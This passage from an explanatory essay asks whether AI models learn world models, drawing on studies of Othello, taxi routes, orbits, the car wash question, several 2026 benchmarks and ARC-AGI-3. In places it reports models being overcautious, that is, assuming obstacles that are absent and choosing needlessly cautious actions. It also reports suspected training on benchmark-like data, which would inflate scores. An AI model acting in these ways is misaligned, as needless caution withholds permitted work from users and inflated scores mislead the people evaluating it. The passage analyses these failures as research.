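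This is strong evidence against the claim that predicting sequences can teach a network only surface patterns. But it doesn't establish that the model had a complete and tidy representation of the game. Other researchers examined an Othello model in 2024 and described it as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that together usually give the right board. Also, the board describes the current state, whereas the theorem concerns a model that predicts what each action will lead to. Finally, Othello suits the experiment unusually well because the list of moves fully determines the board, while a written account of an office leaves out most of what happens there.

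### A street map with impossible streets

A year later, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that gives good directions has learned the map. They trained language models on turn-by-turn routes between places where New York taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. The models produced valid routes almost every time, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from their internal activity. By the standards of the Othello work, the models seemed to have learned Manhattan's street map.

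The researchers then used a stricter test. A model that has learned the map should accept the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead, and different continuations if the routes reach different intersections. The models often failed. When the researchers reconstructed the map that would explain the models' routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran in physically impossible directions or passed over other streets.

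The errors in the model's map hardly mattered on ordinary trips, but when one test forced detours on about 1 per cent of turns, the share of successful trips fell from nearly all to roughly two thirds. A model can therefore do very well on ordinary trips with a badly wrong map, because those trips rarely depend on the parts that are wrong.

Models trained on random trips formed a more accurate map than models trained on efficient routes. Random trips include turns that no sensible driver would take, which show how the rest of the road network connects. Records of competent work may therefore be a poor source for teaching judgment, because they contain few examples of what happens after a bad decision.

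### Accurate orbits and the wrong gravity

Both experiments examined what a model does on the task it was trained for. A follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examined how a model learns something new. A few examples never settle the answers in other cases, so every learner has to lean towards some answers over others. This tendency is its inductive bias. A physicist who sees a few measurements of a planet will lean towards explanations that involve mass and distance, and a model that has learned the same physics should too.

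The inductive bias probe tests this in four steps:

1. The researchers choose the world model they want to test for, such as the positions of the discs on an Othello board.
2. They create many small sets of examples whose answers depend only on the state of that world. For Othello, they gave each board position a label of 0 or 1 at random, and made 100 sets of 100 examples.
3. They train a separate copy of the model on each set.
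4. They compare the copies' answers on new inputs. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

The labels are arbitrary, so no single answer is correct on the new inputs. The researchers only check whether the model treats identical situations alike.

Their main case was planetary motion. They trained a network of 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. It learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is. But on the probe, the model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

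The researchers also trained the model a little further to predict gravitational force. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different, meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas didn't include distance. When the program was given predictions from a very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

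The five formulas show that the model didn't use Newton's law, but they are weaker evidence that it had developed five laws of its own. If a model's force predictions are bad, a program that searches for a simple formula will fit the errors, and it will probably fit them differently in each sample. Vafa and colleagues write cautiously in one place that the model extrapolates "as if" it constructs different laws, but elsewhere they state outright that it recovers a different law for each slice of data.

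A model can predict well without learning the right physics because its task doesn't require it. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and predicted them very well decades before Isaac Newton explained them with forces. A network given part of an orbit can likewise continue the curve without representing the forces that cause it. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a model that predicts only positions gains little from representing that mass.

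This may make the force test seem unfair, since the model could hardly infer masses that its data barely reveal. The researchers anticipated part of this problem. When they tested the size of the force, they gave the model two true values from each new orbit, so it only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and it did no better. However, they cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. In that study, the data were sufficient for a learner with suitable assumptions, which counts against the claim that data cannot supply a world model.

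In Othello, two different boards sometimes allow exactly the same next moves, and Vafa and colleagues found that their models tended to treat such boards as alike. When they trained one to draw the board, it often got squares wrong but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves. The models had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but less about its other details. This fits the theorem's result about immediate goals, although a model that predicts legal moves isn't formally the kind of agent the theorem covers. Training that rewards only the next step doesn't force a model to learn distinctions that matter only later.

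But the probe may also understate what these models know. The type of network used for the orbits scored 0.70 for treating identical Othello boards alike after training on Othello games, and 0.71 without that training, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the same training raised its accuracy at identifying which colour had more discs from 75 to 96 per cent. The network had clearly learned something useful about the board that the probe's tiny sets of random labels didn't reveal. Across the five types of network tested, however, the probe's results correlated with performance on three such new tasks, strongly for one and moderately for the other two.

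All these models were small, and the researchers trained them from scratch on a single kind of data. The experiments therefore show what a model can fail to learn from prediction, but not what a large language model has learned. Vafa and colleagues could not run the full probe on commercial models because they would have had to retrain them many times. They instead gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked the models to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor.

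The prompt said that the data described a planet orbiting a sun, but not that the numbers to predict were forces. The three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and used 2025 models that have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence of what current systems would do. It does illustrate how a system can know something but not use it when the prompt doesn't mention it.

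### Is text the wrong source?

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks language models learn from the wrong material, and he expects training on text to leave large gaps in their common sense. Babies and animals learn that unsupported objects fall and that hidden objects still exist mostly by watching and acting, without any language. People rarely write such things down because everyone already knows them. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun's paper, instead proposes training systems to predict what happens in the world and then to plan with those predictions.

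He often supports this by comparing quantities of data. In a version from 2024, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received around 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in all. The text used to train a large language model came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, some 50 times less. But a byte of visual data usually tells you less than a byte of text, because most moments look almost exactly like the moment before, while a sentence such as "the backup had been failing since May" sums up months of events. Writers have already done much of the work of turning experience into useful terms, as the objection to McCarthy and Hayes's scepticism about prediction suggested. LeCun's comparison shows how much text leaves out, but not how much of the missing information a particular job requires.

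Predicting every detail of a video would waste effort on things like the movement of leaves. In LeCun's approach, a network instead turns each scene into a compact internal summary and predicts the next summary. The main difficulty, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, is that a network could give every scene the same summary, which would make its predictions perfect but useless. A recent system called LeWorldModel prevents this by pushing the summaries to spread out in a fixed statistical pattern.

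Video also usually doesn't record what anyone did to cause the next scene. A model trained only to continue videos learns what tends to happen, averaged over whatever the people in them were doing, but an agent choosing what to do needs to know what would happen after each possible action. Zhu describes several ways to teach a model the effects of actions. Developers can train it further on a smaller set of recordings that include the actions, or train another model to infer which action probably led from one scene to the next. Google DeepMind's Genie learns a set of possible actions from unlabelled video, though somebody still has to connect these to commands that a real machine can carry out.

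The most direct support for LeCun's programme so far comes from robotics. In 2025 a team at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data could then use the model to plan how to pick up and move objects. The result suggests that a system can learn a good deal about physical objects by watching, and then needs only modest experience of acting. But the movements were short and simple, and the result doesn't show that a system trained on text couldn't acquire the kind of knowledge an office job needs.

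Zhu also sees more value in text than LeCun does. To continue a help-forum post about an emptied folder, a model may have to predict the result of an action. Zhu points out that the same training can also give a model practice at inferring an action from its result and at choosing what to do next. Nobody designed this training to teach how the world works, and how well it covers a subject depends on what people chose to write about.

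Whether such a model counts as a world model depends on the definition. Zhu counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. By this standard, Othello-GPT has a world model, the taxi models have a faulty one, and the orbit predictor has one that predicts positions well but forces badly. Richens and colleagues use the term more strictly, to mean estimates of what each action leads to, with a limit on the error. People who disagree about whether language models have world models are sometimes just using different definitions.

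Zhu's concept of control sufficiency is more useful for judging agents. A representation is control sufficient if an agent relying on it could do as well as one with the full history of its observations and actions. The information this requires depends on the job. A robot that carries drinks needs to know that a full cup spills, which it can learn well from video. An agent working on a shared drive needs to know how people and programs use the files. A recording of the finance team's screens in March would show somebody opening a folder but not what depended on it. The agent would learn more about the consequences of its actions from a log of which people and programs used each file, and of what stopped working after earlier deletions, than from video or ordinary text.

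## Why do language models overlook what was left unsaid?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car, then asked: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments and some readers connected it to the frame problem.

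*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, by the software start-up Opper, then put the question to many more models and made each choose between the two answers. According to the tester's summary on Hacker News, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, 11 models said "drive" on the first run, but only five did so consistently over ten more runs. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were wrong every time.

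The car wash question is useful to researchers because answering it requires no private information. An agent clearing a shared drive may fail because only one colleague knows about a folder. Here the user left out only the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean, which appears many times in the training data of any model trained on the internet. Jo's experiments suggest that the model could already use this fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 20 trials, but it corrected itself in 19 of them when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. That follow-up strongly hinted at the mistake but added no new information about car washes.

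### How the answer changes with distance

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models to find out what drives the answer. The weights of such models are public, so researchers can compute the exact probability of any answer. The seven models were four sizes of Qwen3, the newer Qwen3.5-27B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

The researchers placed the car wash 100 metres away and worded the question in six ways. They didn't let the models write a reply. Instead they added "Final:" after the question and calculated how probable each model made the words "walk" and "drive" at that point. The score is the difference between the two logarithms:

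*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A score of zero means that "walk" and "drive" are equally probable, and a positive score means that "walk" is more probable. At 2.2, "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive".

Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. The highest score amounts to odds of about a million to one in favour of the wrong answer. Two other errands in the test were filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three errands, the six models got only 9 of 108 prompts right.

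Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving makes sense if it is far. A model that applied the fact about the car would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, so its scores would form a flat line below zero. None of the models did this. Their car-wash scores followed an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, high at short distances and falling as the distance grew, and the curve for coffee had much the same shape. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97. These are the results for five of the models:

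| Model | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, first distance favouring "drive" | Coffee, first distance favouring "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

The curves suggest that the models had learned a shortcut of recommending walking if the destination was near and driving if it was far. Mentioning a car wash only lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. For Qwen3-32B, the average drop was 2.9. At 10 metres its preference for walking to get coffee was 8.4, so a drop of that size still left it strongly in favour of walking to the car wash. The models treated the need for the car as one consideration among several, when it should have determined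 the answer.

Ordinary text is a likely source of the shortcut, though the experiment doesn't show where it came from. When people discuss whether to walk or drive, the answer usually depends on distance. The shortcut gives the right answer for a car wash five kilometres away, so a test that used only distant car washes would have missed the problem. Similarly, the taxi models gave good directions until a detour exposed the impossible streets in their maps.

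Li and colleagues also altered parts of the question. When they blanked out the distance, made it vaguer or changed it to 100 kilometres, every model moved towards driving. Changing the goal, for example from washing the car to buying a coffee, usually had a much smaller effect, and not always in the expected direction. This fits the idea of a shortcut, but the comparison is rough because the change to 100 kilometres is far more extreme than the change of goal. The ratio between the two effects varied so much with the replacement text that the researchers treat the result as only qualitative.

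### A right answer without the right reason

GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, preferring driving in all six wordings of the car-wash question and getting 16 of the 18 prompts right across the three errands. But its curve also fell with distance, and the car wash lowered the curve by only 2.5, a smaller drop than in four of the six models that failed. It got the answer right because it never strongly favoured walking. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it made "walk" only about two and a half times as probable as "drive".

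A broader test by the same researchers supports this reading. They wrote everyday questions with various hidden obstacles, let 14 models answer freely, and used another model to grade the replies. On questions where something must be present at the destination, such as the car at a car wash, GPT-OSS-120B was right only 32 per cent of the time, the second-lowest result. Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed every wording of the original question, was right 78 per cent of the time. The results probably differ from the earlier scores partly because the models could now write before settling on an answer, whereas the earlier scores captured something closer to a first reaction.

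Li and colleagues concluded that researchers need to ask each question in two versions, one where the obstacle applies and one where it doesn't. For example, a person who wants to wash their car at the car wash has to drive there, but a person who wants to buy a gift card can walk. A model that answers "drive" in both cases tends to recommend driving, and its correct answer in the first case may not be based on why the car is needed.

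They built 100 such pairs, called CORE-100, in which changing a few words reverses the sensible choice. In one pair, a couch, which is too heavy to carry, becomes a lamp. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the better action in each version. The researchers then measured how often a model chose the action that respects the obstacle, both with the obstacle present and with it absent. The difference between the two rates, called selectivity, is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that ignores the obstacle or always assumes it.

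Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time the obstacle was present, but also in 18 per cent of trials when it was absent. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 92 and 31 per cent. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had rates of 99 and 12 per cent, for a selectivity of 0.88, close to the human raters' 0.87. The human figure is inflated, though, because the researchers chose the questions using those same ratings.

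All ten models assumed an obstacle that wasn't there more often than they overlooked a real one. A reputation for caution would be a poor reason to trust an agent to clear a shared drive, because an agent that treats every old file as important will never clear it. Overlooking a real obstacle was still common on questions about presence, where the models chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with at least 92 per cent for every other kind of obstacle. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model said "drive" only 46 per cent of the time, though the car has to be there. Not all language models have this weakness, as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the presence questions.

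### Noticing the problem and carrying on

Distance is one of many details that can distract a model. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) use the term salience bias for the tendency to work on prominent details, especially numbers, while overlooking what the task requires. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling a battery-electric car with petrol or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests read like ordinary planning problems and contain an average of six prices, distances, times or other numbers that can prompt a model to calculate.

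A model passes if it points out the impossibility and declines to work out the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, with 54.8 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5 per cent. Eight models scored below 30 per cent. Scores fell as the number of distracting figures rose.

Some models noticed the problem and then produced the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44 per cent of cases, and noticed the problem and declined in 27 per cent. Wu and colleagues state that GLM-5.1 complied 86 per cent of the time after recognising the problem, but they leave out the replies in which it recognised the problem and declined. Including those replies brings the share below two thirds. The grading is also strict, since a reply that warns the user early on and then does the requested sums counts as a failure, though some users might find it acceptable.

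To test whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked again without the distracting story. The models then gave a passing answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from suppressed rather than missing knowledge. This is convincing for these cases but unsurprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem in their first replies. The researchers didn't repeat the test on cases where a model never noticed anything wrong, so some of those may reflect real ignorance.

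### The same template in two prompts

If the models have the knowledge, a better prompt might bring it out. Jo had a practical reason to study this, because an interview-coaching product called InterviewMate had answered "drive" when other systems said "walk", and nobody knew which part of its instructions was responsible. Jo tested the parts separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials for each combination:

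| Instructions given to the model | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user and her car | 30% |
| Role and reasoning template | 85% |
| Role, template and facts about the user and her car | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

The STAR template is an instruction to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. It contains no information about cars, but it helped much more than the facts about the user, which included that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway.

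According to Jo, the template helps because it makes the model write down the goal before it recommends anything. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, including its own, so once it has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation. With the template and role alone, the stated task was about the car in all 17 successful trials and about the person in the three failures. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from one question and one model.

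The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the same template on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials when the template was in a ten-line prompt. When the template was in InterviewMate's real prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

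Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One reply began "Short answer: Walk.", then went through the template and correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash. But Jo's scoring patterns detected no mention of this requirement in 33 of the 40 replies to the long prompt, so in most cases the model didn't reason correctly even after answering. The long prompt also differed from the short one in many ways. For example, it cast the model as a candidate in a job interview, which may have mattered as much as the order of answer and reasoning.

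Neither of Jo's experiments included a version of the question in which walking was right, so they can't show whether the template improves judgment or just makes the model say "drive" more often. Li and colleagues tested three similar prompts on both versions of their questions, using four models. The prompts told the model to think step by step, list the conditions for achieving the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because the model began to find obstacles that weren't there. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check first whether a request was feasible raised its SaliTrap score substantially, but SaliTrap has no feasible requests, so it can't show whether the instruction does harm on those.

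### Having knowledge and using it

These experiments support a distinction between having knowledge in the weights and using it in a decision. The model that recommended walking could explain its mistake as soon as someone pointed it out. Adding the missing facts to the context window didn't reliably help, as the example of the Honda in the driveway shows. People can also fail to apply what they know, as Ryle's chess player did.

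More text about car washes would probably not help a model that has the relevant fact but relies on distance as a shortcut. It needs training that penalises the shortcut, with examples in which the obvious cue leads to the wrong answer and others in which it leads to the right one. The results also count against a simple version of the claim that language models fail at common sense because nobody writes down the obvious, since at least in this case the model had learned the relevant fact.

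But the line between the two isn't sharp. Someone who can state a fact when prompted but never thinks of it when it matters arguably doesn't fully know it. Knowing when a fact is relevant may itself be the tacit part of the knowledge, and people rarely write about it. A sceptic could accept every result about the car wash and still say that models had learned the facts from text but not the sense of when to use them. That is harder to defend as a general rule now that the strongest recent models get near-perfect results on presence questions. But these models also tend to see obstacles that aren't there, which suggests that they haven't fully acquired this sense either.

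### From puzzles to agents

An agent may also need a fact that is in neither the request nor its weights, so it has to suspect that something matters and look for it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 simulated iPhone tasks. These involve unstated goals, the needs of users with disabilities, private information, or irreversible actions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space.

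Each task is a short text file that lists a few apps and settings, their current state, the actions available and the rules by which they affect each other. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone. (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter call this simulator the "World Model", but it is not a representation inside the agent.) The agent sees the user's request and the available actions, but not the state of the settings or the rules. It takes one action at a time, and the simulator reports the result. It can't ask the user anything. When the agent declares the task complete or reaches 50 steps, a third model checks the outcome against a list of requirements. The agent passes only if the outcome meets all of them.

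In one task, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's AirPods, and asks the agent to connect them. The phone is already playing the podcast through the user's own AirPods. Connecting the new pair takes two actions, and an agent that stopped there would have done what the user literally asked. But with a stereo recording, each person would hear only one of the two channels, so the agent should switch on mono audio, which plays both channels in each AirPod. The phone's balance is also set far to the right, at 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is the centre, so one listener would hear much less than the other. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to resume it.

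GPT-5 passed this task in eight steps. It listed the audio devices, paired the colleague's AirPods, checked which pair was connected and switched to the new one. Then it looked up the audio settings, explaining that each person should hear the full podcast. It turned on mono audio, moved the balance to 0.5 and restarted playback. Across 11 models, 89 per cent of agents turned on mono audio but only 11 per cent also centred the balance. Most of them evidently had the less obvious knowledge, about stereo sound, but missed the balance setting, which they could have read from the same screen.

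Even this task has a debatable answer. The user may have set the balance to the right because of poor hearing in one ear, in which case a careful assistant would restore it afterwards. The list of requirements doesn't include this, although Sirdeshmukh and Wetter elsewhere criticise agents for failing to restore a user's settings.

The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent of the tasks. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent, while its successors GPT-5.1 and the standard GPT-5.2 passed 20.5 and 33.7 per cent. Models often met only some of a task's requirements, and missing one was enough to fail. GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 73 per cent of the requirements in each task. Giving models more time to reason raised scores by at most 1.5 percentage points.

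Many failures came from acting without looking first. In one case, a user wanted captions for a lecture playing on an Apple TV, and most agents turned them on for the phone. In another, a user wanted to archive old documents, and 68 per cent of agents did so without checking the files' records, which showed that some were awaiting legal review. This closely resembles the shared-drive problem. If asked, the agents could surely have explained that a company shouldn't archive documents its lawyers are still reviewing, but they didn't account for the possibility that some of these files were under review.

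### Are these tests fair?

In real life, people don't ask whether to walk to a car wash. The question is also more misleading than ordinary requests, because offering two options implies that both are possible, so a cooperative listener might assume that the car is already there. Test designers also select for difficulty. Wu and colleagues rewrote and filtered their requests to make strong models fail. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Scores of 54.8 and 48.3 per cent are therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant makes such mistakes in ordinary use. On Li and colleagues' 142 questions with hidden obstacles, which are less contrived, 14 models averaged 84 per cent.

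The experiments still explain why models fail, despite the selection. An optical illusion can reveal how vision works even though it is unrepresentative of what people usually see. Similarly, the distance curves show that a model may use the shortcut even where the shortcut happens to give the right answer. Rare mistakes may also matter more than many correct decisions when an agent can delete files.

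People miss cues too. Opper had a survey company ask 10,000 people the same question, and only 71.5 per cent said "drive", about the same as GPT-5 and better than 48 of the 53 models. The respondents reportedly answered in mobile apps instead of watching an advertisement, with no reward for being right, so some probably didn't read carefully. Still, the result shows that not everyone sees the answer at once. A person who gave the wrong answer would presumably notice on the way out, because the errand would remind them of the car. An agent gets a similar reminder only if it checks the state of things as it works, and results on the iPhone tasks suggest that many agents don't.

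The car wash question is now a weak test because it is so well known. In one answer published by Opper, the model Sonar Pro correctly chose to take the car and referred to the "AI car wash test" by name. Tests with less famous questions show mixed progress. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, scored about ten and four percentage points higher on SaliTrap than their predecessors. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, passed only 14.4 per cent of SaliTrap, less than the older DeepSeek R1. A model that chooses well between two short options may still accept an impossible plan when the request is full of numbers, so success on one of these tests isn't enough to predict the result on the other.

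## How do agents cope with situations that are new to them?

The car wash question tests whether a model uses a fact it already has. Agents also encounter things that no training data describes, such as a records program that a company wrote for its own use. A new employee can learn such a program by trying things out or by reading the manual. Two benchmarks from early 2026 test these abilities in language models. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a small game without instructions, while CL-Bench gives it a long document full of unfamiliar rules and a task that requires applying them.

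Models did very badly on both at first. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 then rose from under 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent in a little over five months, although the higher figure depends on how much the model is allowed to remember.

### Games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that researchers should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not by how well it does any one task. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. Earlier versions used still puzzles, while this one consists of 135 games that the foundation's studio made by hand. Anyone can play 25 of them. The other 110 are private, and the foundation made them harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

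The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win, and how to reply. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player therefore has to explore, learn to predict how the game responds, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has at least six levels. Random key presses occasionally solve the first, and later levels combine what the player should have learned so far.

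The games' designers assumed only a few kinds of knowledge, which they treat as innate: objects persist and can collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go". If a game showed a key and a locked door, a model could draw on many descriptions of games in which keys open doors, so its success would be weak evidence that it can work out something new.

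This rule makes ARC-AGI-3 a clean test of learning by exploration, but it also excludes most of the knowledge an office worker relies on. The games don't involve what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, such as knowing whether it is rude to move a colleague's folder.

### How the scoring works

For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the agent took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

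level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25 per cent on the level and one that needs 40 scores about 6 per cent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. ARC Prize ends a run when the agent has used five times the human median number of actions for a level, so an agent that tries everything blindly usually scores nothing. Later levels also count for more. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21. An agent that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than full marks on a level, but this can't make up for levels it never finished.

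Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level. The baseline used at launch was stricter. The Decoder's March news report, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, describes it as the second-best result among the ten players.

ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people finished each game. But OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. A model's score near 100 per cent is therefore well above an ordinary player's, and a score of 0.5 per cent is still far below it.

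### What went wrong in spring 2026

The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent that spring. To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of these two models playing the public games, along with their written reasoning. The resulting *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three ways the models failed.

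Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the bucket by its fourth step and the key that poured or dipped paint by its sixth. It never combined them into a plan, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones described in their training data. GPT-5.5 suggested that ls20, a game about key combinations, might be Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out rows of bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's reasoning that "the central object might be the ball." In other runs, models mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong. The designers had removed cultural symbols so that knowledge of other games would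 not help, but the models applied that knowledge anyway and wasted moves.

The last failure was winning a level without understanding how the game worked. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The game is about pushing things and matching shapes, but the first level could be won with the wrong theory. On the second level, the model kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

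Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a theory, often a wrong one, and stick to it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to think of the right theory but less likely to act on it. In ar25, where movements are mirrored, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

This analysis is better evidence of how the models failed than of how often, because ARC Prize published examples instead of counts. It had coding agents compare each model's reasoning with a written solution, and people then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate test mode because the standard test didn't return it.

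The Decoder expected the findings to encourage critics who say that language models match patterns and don't build causal models of the world. Their view was a fair reading of these two models in these games, but it did not hold for long.

### The scores rise

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article from July, Alberto reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. He notes that Sol scored nearly 20 times as high as GPT-5.5, which was three months older, but still failed at games that most people find easy. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent and solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning and noted that the model had translated some games into algebra, including equations for reflections.

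Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, which could explain its gains on that benchmark. It was the first Claude model the company developed after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness puzzle built on common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised them instead of discovering them. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, but his test can't show what Anthropic did.

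### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize decided at the start to test models with as little surrounding software, or harness, as possible, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who prepared it. An early trial seemed to justify the decision. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, TR87, but stayed at zero on another, BP35. The engineers' strategies evidently worked only on some games.

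But even a minimal harness has to determine what a model remembers. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official one had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was, for two reasons:

- After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.
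- Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. Sol then lost its early moves too.

OpenAI replaced these with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation when it no longer fits in the context window. Neither setting contains any information about the games, but Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

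Sol's 38.3 per cent came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2 per cent from harder private ones, so the scores do not support the claim in some coverage that Sol had overtaken Opus 5. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in the result. Still, Chollet accepted the main point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings available to every customer fair, as long as testers report them.

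ARC Prize has since reported results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model keeps only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the model's developer designed. For an OpenAI model, these are retained reasoning, which outsiders can't read, and compaction.

### Memory and reasoning

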